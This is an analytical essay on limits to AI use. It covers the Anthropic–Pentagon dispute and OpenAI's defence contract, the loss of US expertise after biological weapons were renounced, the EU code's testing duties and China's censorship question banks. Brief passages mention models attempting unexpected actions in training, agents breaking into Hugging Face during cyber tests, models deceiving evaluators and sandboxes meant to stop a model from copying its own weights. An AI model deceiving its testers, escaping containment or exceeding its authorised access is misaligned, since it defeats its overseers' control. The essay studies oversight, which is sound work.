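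The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. The Department threatened to drop Anthropic, to designate it a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. The Act, which Ford (2026) describes in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* as Cold War legislation, gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

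Anthropic held to its refusal, and federal agencies were then ordered to stop using its products. In late October 2026, a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* still described Anthropic as on a Pentagon blacklist, but also reported that the company had expanded an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government.

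### The case for leaving lawful use to the government

There is a serious argument for the Department's position. Voters elect the government, not the heads of AI companies. Congress can restrict what the armed forces do, and courts can rule on surveillance. If a supplier may decide during an operation that a use violates its terms, commanders have to plan around that supplier's reading of the contract, and around several such readings if there are several suppliers.

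Amodei conceded much of this. He wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He also accepted that the Department may choose other contractors, and offered to help it switch without disrupting its work.

He answers that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A defender of the Department could reply that Congress should then change the law, and that a supplier should not write stricter rules into its contract.

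That reply works well against a supplier that claims a veto over a service it has already sold without conditions, but much less well against a company that states its conditions beforehand and accepts losing the contract. A government that dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere. The threat to compel Anthropic by law went further than that, and is difficult to defend as simply choosing a contractor.

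According to OpenAI, the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who would decide whether a doubtful case counted as surveillance than about surveillance itself.

### The limits in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day after Amodei's statement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that OpenAI will not support. Two are mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, much as in Anthropic's case. The third is high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

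The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and then adds restrictions. The Department may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Because the Department writes its own policy, it has much control over where this restriction applies. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The contract wording OpenAI published cites a specific dated version of the military directive on autonomous weapons.

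The original wording on surveillance ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data the government has bought. This addresses Amodei's main example. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

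OpenAI claims that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because of how it delivers the models. They run only on cloud servers, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI operates its own safeguards, including classifiers it can update, and does not supply versions without safety training. Engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

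OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. This is reasonable for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. It is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable connection, because a server could choose targets and transmit them. In that case, protection depends on the contract and on somebody noticing a violation.

### Why a limit on use needs sight of the use

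A tester can measure a capability without involving a customer, by questioning the model directly. For example, she could use invented people to test how well a model combines location records into a profile. These tests can't show whether an agency has used the model to profile real Americans. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model needs a right of access, which only the customer can grant on a classified network.

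Suppose a company can inspect a share v of what the customer does, its classifiers flag a share d of the violations there, and its reviewers correctly recognise a share j of those. The company finds

v × d × j

of all violations. If each violation has the same chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance that the company finds none after k violations is (1 − vdj)ᵏ. The table assumes a good classifier, with d at 90%, and good reviewers, with j at 80%.

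| Share of use the company can inspect | Share of violations it finds | Chance of finding none after five violations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 0.2% |
| A quarter | 18% | 37% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

The bottom row applies to a company that sends a model to a classified network and receives no logs. A better classifier makes no difference there, and the lack of recorded violations is no evidence that the customer has kept to the terms. A company that receives logs but has no cleared staff is hardly better off. Its classifier may flag a conversation, but nobody at the company is allowed to read it, so j is zero.

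OpenAI's arrangement provides for some access, which is an improvement on a written promise, but the company hasn't published enough to show how much access. It doesn't state how many cleared researchers there are, whether they can read all conversations or only a selection, or whom they may tell about a suspected breach. They couldn't simply alert the public or colleagues who lack clearances. The government also grants security clearances and can withdraw them, so the Department has some control over who monitors it.

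Surveillance would be hard to recognise even with full logs. Amodei was concerned that AI can combine individually harmless pieces of data. Requests to clean up a table, match two lists or summarise a person's travel may also look harmless individually, so a classifier that judges them one at a time could pass them all. The company would have to review long series of requests together, as Anthropic did for the nuclear conversations its classifier had flagged. It would also need to know whose data it was and how the agency had obtained it. The contract bans "intentional" surveillance, and a log of requests is weak evidence of what an official intended.

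OpenAI says that other developers have reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It offers no evidence for this, and it was competing for the same contract. But Amodei's statement covers only what the contracts allow, not who checks for forbidden uses or how Anthropic would have discovered one. If Anthropic had no cleared reviewers or logs, its two limits depended on the Department's honesty and on the chance that somebody would report a violation.

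If OpenAI finds a violation, its stated remedy is to terminate the contract. That is drastic for a single incident, particularly one the company can't describe in public. OpenAI has also seen what the Department did to the last supplier that insisted on its limits. A smaller remedy, such as blocking one kind of request or suspending one office's access, would be easier to use. OpenAI runs the servers and the classifiers, so it could probably do this technically, but it is unclear from the published wording whether the Department has agreed to it.

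## What the United States lost when it gave up biological weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw their models from a customer they distrust. A government that suspects a rival of making forbidden weapons has no comparable control, and it often knows even less about the rival's activities than the companies know about their customers'. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and for the next twenty years it knew little about the much larger programme that the Soviet Union was building in breach of a treaty both countries had signed. Davis (1999) argues in *Nuclear blindness* that the renunciation helped cause this ignorance, because the West lost the people who understood such weapons. No AI company has kept a prohibition in place for nearly as long, so the case is useful for studying what happens to an institution that gives up a capability but still has to detect it in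 others.

### A ban with an exception for defence

The American biological weapons programme began during the Second World War, out of concern that enemies might use such weapons. In 1942 a scientific committee advised the government that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense". This is close to the argument that a country that gives up a weapon loses the knowledge it needs to defend against it. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) describes how officials in Washington came to accept the committee's principle and how the military went on to build production plants and an arsenal.

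President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969. Okutani writes that officials had concluded the weapons were of little military use to the United States and created a great deal of risk. The order, issued by national security adviser Henry Kissinger, confined future work to defence but allowed research into offensive aspects "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". According to a study prepared for the decision, even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research. Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* quotes the study's distinction between the two kinds of programme. A defensive programme would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, and an offensive one on mass production and turning agents into weapons.

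The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has a similar exception. Article I prohibits making or keeping biological agents and toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" can justify both the kind and the amount. It also prohibits weapons and means of delivery designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Britain's draft would also have banned research aimed at production, but American and Soviet diplomats dropped the word "research". *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* points out that the convention, unlike the later treaty on chemical weapons, has no inspections or enforcement agency.

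American scientists could therefore still study a good deal, but they seem to have stopped more work than the rules required. According to Okutani, the large open-air tests and the modelling of attacks' effects both ended. The army's medical institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland spent about $23 million a year, in 2006 prices, mostly on vaccines and treatments. It usually examined a threat only when it had a treatment to test, and the rules forbade anyone to make a pathogen more virulent. It depended on the intelligence agencies for information about foreign weapons.

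The change also had benefits. The work was now unclassified, so foreign scientists could join it and help run vaccine trials abroad. The institute's publications rose from a few dozen a year around 1970 to about 100 a year in the 1980s. The offensive programme had not produced many defences anyway. By 1969, after hundreds of tests, the country had only two vaccines that specialists considered both safe and effective against the agents it had made into weapons, and it had no plans for protecting civilians. The one successful vaccine of the war years, against a cattle disease, came from an American and Canadian project that started without any study of the disease as a weapon.

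### What the defectors revealed

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up the organisation later known as Biopreparat, which hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. Davis estimates that at its height it employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Another 15,000 or so worked at Ministry of Defence establishments. The Soviet authorities guarded the programme more closely than their nuclear weapons.

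The West had some hints of this. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reports that American intelligence officials suspected Moscow of cheating. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons facility at Sverdlovsk. Even so, a senior British official that year called the threat from biological weapons "nebulous".

In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected. A British and American technical team made the first visit to Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The organisation's former senior deputy director, Kanadjan Alibekov, defected in 1992, and the two governments became confident enough to challenge Russia openly. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the offensive programme had existed since the convention began, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for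 Fighting Infectious Diseases*. Western experts still had not entered the Ministry of Defence sites when Davis wrote in 1999, and he described the capability there as largely unknown.

### Lost expertise or lack of sources

Davis writes that knowledgeable staff retired or moved to other work, intelligence desks closed, and budgets shrank. This plausibly damaged the West's ability to recognise a weapons programme. People who make weapons learn things from failed trials that they rarely write down. One of them might understand the purpose of an odd building or purchase when a newcomer who had read all the reports would not. When such people retire and there is no programme to train successors, their knowledge is lost. Miller and colleagues write that by the 1990s the United States "knew relatively little" about how the weapons it had given up worked.

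But the evidence for this explanation is thin. Davis doesn't count the departures or identify a piece of intelligence that a veteran would have understood and a newcomer missed. The loss was also gradual. Bill Patrick, who had led product development at Fort Detrick, stayed on after 1969 to do defensive work, according to *Germs* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001). And under the ban, the government could have kept paying analysts to watch Soviet laboratories, so the closure of intelligence desks is better evidence that the work had low priority than that giving up the weapons erodes expertise.

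Davis puts much of the blame on "nuclear blindness", by which he means the belief of successive governments that only the size of the explosion matters. He adds that Nixon's declaration gave the impression that biological weapons were uncontrollable and that the American ones had failed, when in fact they were usable. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon meant to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons weren't worth the effort. If Western officials came to believe this too, they would have found it hard to see why Moscow would spend so much on them.

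The years before 1969 are a problem for Davis's explanation. During the Second World War the United States and Britain were doing offensive research themselves but had little solid intelligence, so they assumed that their enemies had made at least as much progress. According to an estimate from January 1944, it was "safe to assume" that Germany was well ahead in work on anthrax. Germany turned out to have no such programme, and Japan had one but used quite different methods. In 1949 another American committee suggested that the country might be behind, without knowing what its rivals had.

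The United States thus overestimated Germany's biological weapons programme while running an offensive programme of its own, and underestimated the Soviet Union's after giving that programme up. Its scientists could learn from their own weapons work what was possible, but not what another country was doing. The Soviet Union had far more expertise but made a similar mistake. According to Davis, it did not believe the United States would be so foolish as to give up its biological weapons.

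How much intelligence agencies understand about a rival's programme depends heavily on their sources. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they can observe 2% of the programme and their analysts correctly interpret 40% of what they see. They then understand 0.8% of the programme. Better analysts who correctly interpret 80% would raise that only to 1.6%, while a defector who let the original analysts see half of the programme would raise it to 20%.

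The Sverdlovsk outbreak is the best evidence for Davis's argument, because information reached the West and an official still dismissed the threat. Experienced weapons scientists might have persuaded him otherwise. But Davis also credits the West's own technical experts with convincing their governments between 1989 and 1991, so some people could still interpret the evidence when they had enough of it. Four years after Pasechnik's defection, an American military intelligence centre listed about 40 features that help to distinguish a weapons plant from a legitimate one, and Leitenberg considers the list reasonably good. Its compilers had no offensive programme to learn from, though they may have learned a lot from the defectors.

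Soviet secrecy therefore probably explains most of the West's ignorance of the programme's size. The end of American offensive work may have made governments slower to believe the hints they had, but giving the subject low priority could have had the same effect.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In the late 1990s American agencies secretly tried to recover some of the missing knowledge by imitating steps a weapons maker would take. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, and Miller and colleagues describe three projects.

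| Project | Agency | What it was meant to find out | Status in September 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | How well a small Soviet-designed bomb would spread its contents | Finished, after tests of an incomplete model |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Whether someone could build a production plant from commercial equipment | Finished, after a trial plant in Nevada made harmless substitutes |
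| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Whether the American anthrax vaccine worked against a modified strain that Russian scientists had reported | Strain not yet made, final approval pending |

Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the agency apparently also wanted Bacchus to show whether a small plant gives off signs that would let others identify it. A plant making a harmless substance may be a good proxy for testing this. It is a weaker test of what terrorists could do, because Pentagon experts built it. Their success shows that having to use commercial equipment is no great obstacle to people with their skills.

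For Clear Vision and Jefferson, the agencies first tried to avoid making the bomb and the strain themselves. The CIA tried to find or buy one of the Soviet bombs. American officials asked Russia for a sample of the modified strain, which Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. Russia promised one but never sent it. A vaccine test needs the actual strain or a copy of it, much as the later study of DNA screening needed redesigned sequences to count how many the software missed.

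Miller and colleagues made the projects public on 4 September 2001. The White House acknowledged the research and called it purely defensive, as RFE/RL (2001) reported the next day. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that all the work had gone through legal review, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress. But former officials told the reporters that the Pentagon had not informed the White House about the Nevada plant, that the White House had learned of the bomb project only after it began, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programmes. The CIA said it had briefed the National Security Council's staff and the congressional oversight committees, but Tucker writes that Congress had not heard about the change in policy. The agencies were regaining technical knowledge, but the people who should have decided how far to go often didn't know the work existed.

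The new research did not make up for poor sources either. In 2002 a senior State Department official, John Bolton, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Two years later he repeated the charge but conceded that the intelligence was problematic and came partly from sources that might not be reliable. Leitenberg notes that the United States offered no evidence, and that it had itself been experimenting with anthrax continuously since 1969. An outside group visited nine Cuban facilities in October 2002, but only five of them were among the eleven Cuba had declared under the convention. The visits were not meant as inspections and could hardly have settled the question.

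### Lawful defence or forbidden development

The bomb model caused the sharpest legal dispute. The CIA's lawyers, and a review by several departments under a White House lawyer, concluded that the convention allowed it because the purpose was defensive. A State Department official replied that the convention bans developing weapons, so even a partial model is illegal whatever its purpose.

Legal scholars whom Tucker cites based a similar objection on the two parts of Article I. The first part, on agents, makes an exception for protective purposes, but the second, on weapons and delivery systems, does not. The scholars argue that this difference is deliberate, since a country could otherwise collect every component of a biological weapon and call it defensive research. Their argument is strong but not conclusive, because the second part covers only equipment "designed" for hostile use. The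 Soviet bomb was designed for that, but it is less clear whether an incomplete copy built to measure the danger was.

The government's own guidelines were stricter than its lawyers' reading of the convention. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, then national security adviser, listed the activities that the convention permits. The list includes "vulnerability studies", but Tucker says it does not authorise creating new pathogens or ways of turning them into weapons, and he thinks the secret projects clearly went beyond it. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, former chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, called the administration's reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, judged the research "foolish, but not illegal" and objected mainly to the secrecy.

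Secrecy matters here because outsiders can judge such work only by its purpose. In 1970 Leitenberg looked for characteristics that would separate offensive from defensive research, but found that his conclusions depended largely on what he already knew or suspected about the country's overall programme. He later acknowledged that this was circular. The United States had left the three projects out of the annual declarations it made to reassure other parties to the convention. Officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a suspect country had run the same experiments. Foreign governments said little in public, but a European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others" to present questionable work as defence.

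By 2004 the Bush administration was expanding this kind of research through a new centre at Fort Detrick, and Tucker argued that it would do more harm than good. As far as the public record showed, terrorists' efforts with biological weapons were rudimentary. Analysts who try to predict an enemy's next weapon tend to imagine what they would build themselves, as in the wartime estimates of German progress. Tucker calls this mirror-imaging. He also feared that an insider might steal a new pathogen, and that rival states would react to American capabilities by starting their own programmes, whatever the intentions behind the American work. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, likewise concludes that the projects make attacks more likely, because they weaken the international norm against deliberately causing disease.

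Defenders of the research reply that a government can't prepare for every conceivable threat and needs some way to tell which ones are real. In *Biological threat characterization research*, Petro and Carus (2005) point out that threat assessors often lack clear or timely information, while advances in biology and the possibility of crude attacks by small groups keep adding to what they must consider. Petro and Carus want laboratory data to guide biodefence spending. In Okutani's example of the possible benefit, officials learned of a threat to the water supply that the responsible department could address with a simple change in standards, without publicising the weakness. But a finding like that may not require a new pathogen.

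Tucker and the officials disagreed less about Jefferson than the general argument suggests. Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran the relevant office at the Department of Homeland Security, said that it would not make pathogens more harmful for "what-if" studies, but might test a modified pathogen if validated information indicated that somebody had already made one. Tucker objected to creating new threats in advance, but he would also allow tests of drugs and vaccines against strains that other countries had developed, provided the president authorised each study after a review by several agencies.

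They differed more over supervision. Each agency reviewed its own compliance with the convention, and Tucker feared that the agency's lawyers would be under pressure to find loopholes. He wanted a board from several departments, regular reports to Congress, and treaty declarations that listed even classified projects but left out the dangerous details. Tucker's argument is stronger, because Parker's rule means little unless someone outside the agency can check what counts as validated information.

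### A rival's laboratory and a company's own model

An AI developer has the kind of access that Western governments lacked until 1991. It can question its own model as often as it likes, train a helpful-only version and read conversations on its ordinary service. If it doesn't know what the model can do, that is seldom because someone has hidden the evidence.

A loss of expertise may do more damage at an AI company than it did in the American case. The United States had so few sources on Biopreparat that better analysts could not have discovered much more about it. A developer has far more conversations and test results than its staff can read, so how much it learns depends heavily on who interprets them. Its situation is closer to the Sverdlovsk outbreak, when evidence was available and an official dismissed the threat, than to the years of Soviet concealment.

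A developer can also recover a capability faster. The CIA began Clear Vision 28 years after the renunciation and had to build a physical model under a disputed reading of a treaty. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the forbidden tasks before releasing it and faced no comparable legal obstacle. Experienced staff are harder to replace, both for companies and for governments. But a developer's staff can at least compare their ideas about misuse with what users ask, which makes mirror-imaging easier to correct. Anthropic made this comparison when its nuclear classifier flagged conversations about the news.

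The American experience is more relevant where a company can't see how its model is used, as when a customer runs it on a classified network or a stranger has downloaded the weights. In those cases the company would probably learn of serious misuse from someone involved, as the West learned about Biopreparat, or from the damage.

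## Rules that oblige developers to test what they forbid

President Nixon's order ending the American biological weapons programme allowed research into offensive methods where it was needed for defence but did not require it, and much of the work lapsed. Two current sets of AI rules require developers to stay competent in what those developers forbid. The European rules mainly cover weapons, cyberattacks and other large-scale dangers, and the Chinese rules mainly cover political and other unlawful content.

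### Europe's duty to look for the worst case

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out one way to comply. Their chapter on safety and security lists four risks that a developer must always assess:

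- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A developer that bars all of these uses must still test for them. For each risk, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. OpenAI signed the code, but its May 2026 governance framework has no such levels for manipulation. That is hard to reconcile with the code, which permits other criteria only for risks outside the four.

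The code is less clear about nuclear weapons, because it treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single risk. A developer might therefore set levels for biology alone. Where the answers are secret, the code suggests "proxy evaluations for classified materials", but doesn't explain how someone without a clearance could tell whether a proxy is good. The code lists child sexual abuse material only among the further examples a developer should consider. A voluntary code couldn't protect people from prosecution for testing whether a model can produce such material, which is why Britain needs authorised testers.

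Under the code, testers must bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They must do it in a way that reduces the risk that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them, and with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight American and Chinese developers report. One method it lists is giving a model five attempts at a task and counting the task as passed if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 67% of the time, which is closer to what a patient attacker would get.

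The code accepts data filtering as a safeguard, but developers who filter must still test. If likely attackers could retrain the model on the subject that was filtered out, the developer has to try this too in order to match their skill, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Who does the testing

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues list several signs of this, which are a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having designed a recognised test for the risk, or three years' work in a relevant field. They consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. The team also needs enough computing power, and engineers who can find the refusals and software faults that lower a score.

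The developer must give the team access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, "if it exists". The code doesn't directly require developers to build one, but it would be hard to meet the elicitation requirement with a model that keeps refusing. The developer must also send the European Commission's AI Office a comparison of the model's risks with safeguards in place and with its abilities fully elicited. Bowen and colleagues wanted developers to disclose much the same comparison to public bodies.

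Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The developer can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. It can also skip this if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter most in subjects with few qualified people, where an outside opinion would be especially useful.

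After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. These protections cover only the company's actions, so evaluators could still be prosecuted.

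Wider access makes theft or leaks more likely, so the code adds security requirements. Developers must protect unreleased models against insiders and against outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks and a review of access rights at least every six months. Developers can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The security requirements don't apply if anyone can already download a better model.

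The code also calls for sandboxes, closed environments that stop a model from copying its own weights out of them. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did a different kind of damage, and a developer that protected only its weights would have missed it.

### What the Commission can enforce

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties in the Act regardless. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). TechInformed noted that the early list had no Chinese companies, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the current one.

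Companies that don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the code, although according to the code, following it doesn't conclusively prove that they comply with the Act.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It began with formal requests for information, first sent on 24 August according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), or on 29 August according to *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq). Mondaq describes one set of requests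 about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then test a model itself.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests to the break-ins during cyber tests that summer and reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

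Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers those incidents, because the models were still in testing and not on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the European market. On that reading, the regulator would step in only after a test had gone wrong. The code is broader, since signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But that promise is voluntary, and it is unclear how much of it the Commission could enforce against a company whose model never reached the market.

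### China's banks of forbidden questions

China's rules address a different kind of danger, unlawful content. Developers must keep it out of a model's training and answers, and the rules set numerical requirements for checking this. The figures first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. Companies use it for the safety assessments they file with the authorities before offering a service. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) made the document a national standard and kept nearly all the figures. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025.

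Both texts sort the risks into 31 types. A group of eight is mostly political, covering risks such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but it also includes terrorism and pornography. Nine types concern discrimination. The rest include copyright, privacy and inaccurate advice.

A company must sample each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the source's content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not collect from it. After collection, the company must sample the data again, apply the same limit before training, and then filter all the data that remains.

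The company also needs a list of keywords and three banks of test questions:

| Collection | Minimum size | Required result | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | none | weekly |
| Questions that test for forbidden content | 2,000 | at least 90% of answers acceptable, on 1,000 questions | monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | at least 95% refused, on 300 questions | monthly |
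| Questions the model should answer | 500 | at most 5% refused, on 300 questions | none stated |

Some of these figures are not binding. The 2024 document requires companies to keep the collections up to date and makes the pass marks compulsory, but it only recommends the sizes and intervals, and ignoring a recommendation doesn't change the overall result of an assessment. The 2025 standard lists the 5% limit on sources, the filtering duty and the 90% pass mark among its main requirements, but moves the sizes, refusal rates and intervals to an appendix "for reference".

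### Excluding a subject and keeping questions about it

Suppose a company considers two websites as sources of training data. A sample from one contains 7% forbidden material, so the company rejects the whole site. A sample from the other contains 3%, so the company collects that site's text and removes the forbidden passages.

For each of the eight mostly political risks, the company needs at least 200 keywords, 50 questions that might lead the model to produce forbidden content and 20 questions that the model should refuse. It must also write procedures for deciding whether an answer contains the risk. Its staff need to know what the forbidden answers would be to do this work. So while the company keeps these subjects out of the model's training as far as it can, its staff maintain a collection of questions about them.

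The 2025 standard also recommends keeping the examples that staff have labelled for safety separate from other data. A developer that filters dangerous biology could do the same with the papers its experts have labelled.

The company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political, because the model is also tested on a bank of questions it should answer. At a minimum, these questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes. To pass both this test and the refusal test, a model has to tell permitted questions from forbidden ones within the same subject, which might have been difficult for Rathi and Radford's filtered medical models. On the selectivity measure that Lee and colleagues used for biology, a model that just met both limits would score 1 − 5/95, or about 0.95 out of 1.

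A refusal rate of 5% on permitted questions is still high for a public service. If users asked a million questions about Chinese history and politics, and 1% of them were forbidden, a model that just met both limits would refuse 9,500 forbidden questions and 49,500 permitted ones. About five in six of its refusals would be mistakes. The real share could be lower if the test questions are more sensitive than the ones users ordinarily ask.

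A model trained under China's rules can still learn about the forbidden subjects. The rules allow up to 4% of a hand-checked sample of the training data to contain one of the risks. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed only about twice that share of the main training data, and it had a large effect. Much of the 4% could be copyright infringement or discrimination instead of politics, but if even a modest part were political, the model could learn a good deal from it. For such a model, the refusal tests may matter more than the data filter.

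### Censors who had to learn forbidden history

The people who write and label these questions may not know the subject. In January 2019 the *New York Times* described young recruits at Beyondsoft, a company that screened online content for Chinese media firms. They had grown up under censorship, and some knew little or nothing about the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Beyondsoft had to teach them this history and test them on it before they could recognise and remove references to it. Its staff also visited websites blocked in China to keep the company's database of sensitive terms current.

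The account is good evidence that a ban can leave people unable to enforce it. The recruits could all read Chinese and use the internet, but someone who has never heard of the protests won't recognize a date or picture that alludes to them. The account is weaker evidence of how well training fixes this, since it describes only one company and gives no error rates for censors before and after their lessons.

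The company could fix this because older colleagues still knew the forbidden history and it could reach foreign websites that recorded it. But it had to tell that history to every new recruit. Telling recruits about a massacre poses little risk to the public, but teaching them a weapon design would pose a serious one. An AI developer would therefore want to teach most reviewers the signs of a suspicious request rather than the design itself. America's nuclear agency took this approach when it gave Anthropic a list of indicators.

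Chinese AI rules now require this kind of preparation for annotators, the workers who label training data. TC260 tells companies to train and examine annotators, retrain them regularly and withdraw their permission to work when necessary. The exam must test whether they can identify safety risks. One person labels an item and another reviews it, and for safety data the reviewer must approve every item. Companies also need staff who monitor the service and follow changes in national policy.

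The 2024 document requires a company to take measures such as suspending the service if a user enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the company choose the number. Under either document, a historian who asks five questions about 1989 could lose access just as a committed activist could, unless a member of staff reviews the case.

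### A useful method with a harmful aim

Political censorship keeps people from learning about and discussing what their government has done, and a company that gets better at recognising forbidden history makes that censorship more effective. The European code mostly lists dangers to the public, such as an epidemic or a failed power grid. China's rules mainly protect the authorities from criticism, though they also cover privacy, discrimination and business fraud.

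The aim also affects what the tests mean. A model that answers a permitted question about Chinese history passes the refusal test whether or not the answer is true. Under the accuracy requirement, answers must fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but a false official account might fit mainstream perception. The forbidden categories are also vague. Experts can often agree on whether a laboratory protocol would work, but whether a sentence harms the national image depends on what officials currently think, which helps explain why the keyword list needs weekly updates.

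The method could still be useful for other subjects. A developer that bars help with nerve agents could also keep a bank of dated questions its model should refuse and similar ones it should answer, and have trained staff revise both. It would have to guard the bank more carefully, and would still need to evaluate what the model knows.

China's question banks test whether the public model obeys, like Anthropic's adherence tests rather than its capability evaluations. The Chinese tests don't require a helpful-only version of the model or an estimate of what an attacker could extract. In 2024 TC260 told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it attached no question bank or pass mark to these dangers. The list of 31 risk types doesn't include them.

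### Competence or paperwork

A company in China can meet many of the requirements with records. An assessor following the 2025 standard checks the annotators' competence by reading their training records and exam results and confirming that different people did the labelling and the review. The assessor doesn't have to show any annotator a difficult example. Checks of the training data and the model's answers do involve real samples, so that part of the regime tests performance.

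However, the company writes the questions. Under the 2024 document, it can also carry out the whole assessment itself, as long as its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters sign the report. If its staff know little about a subject, they will probably write easy questions about it, and the model will pass. The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the company uses the same questions for both, the model may learn the answers to the test without learning to recognise new questions on the same subject.

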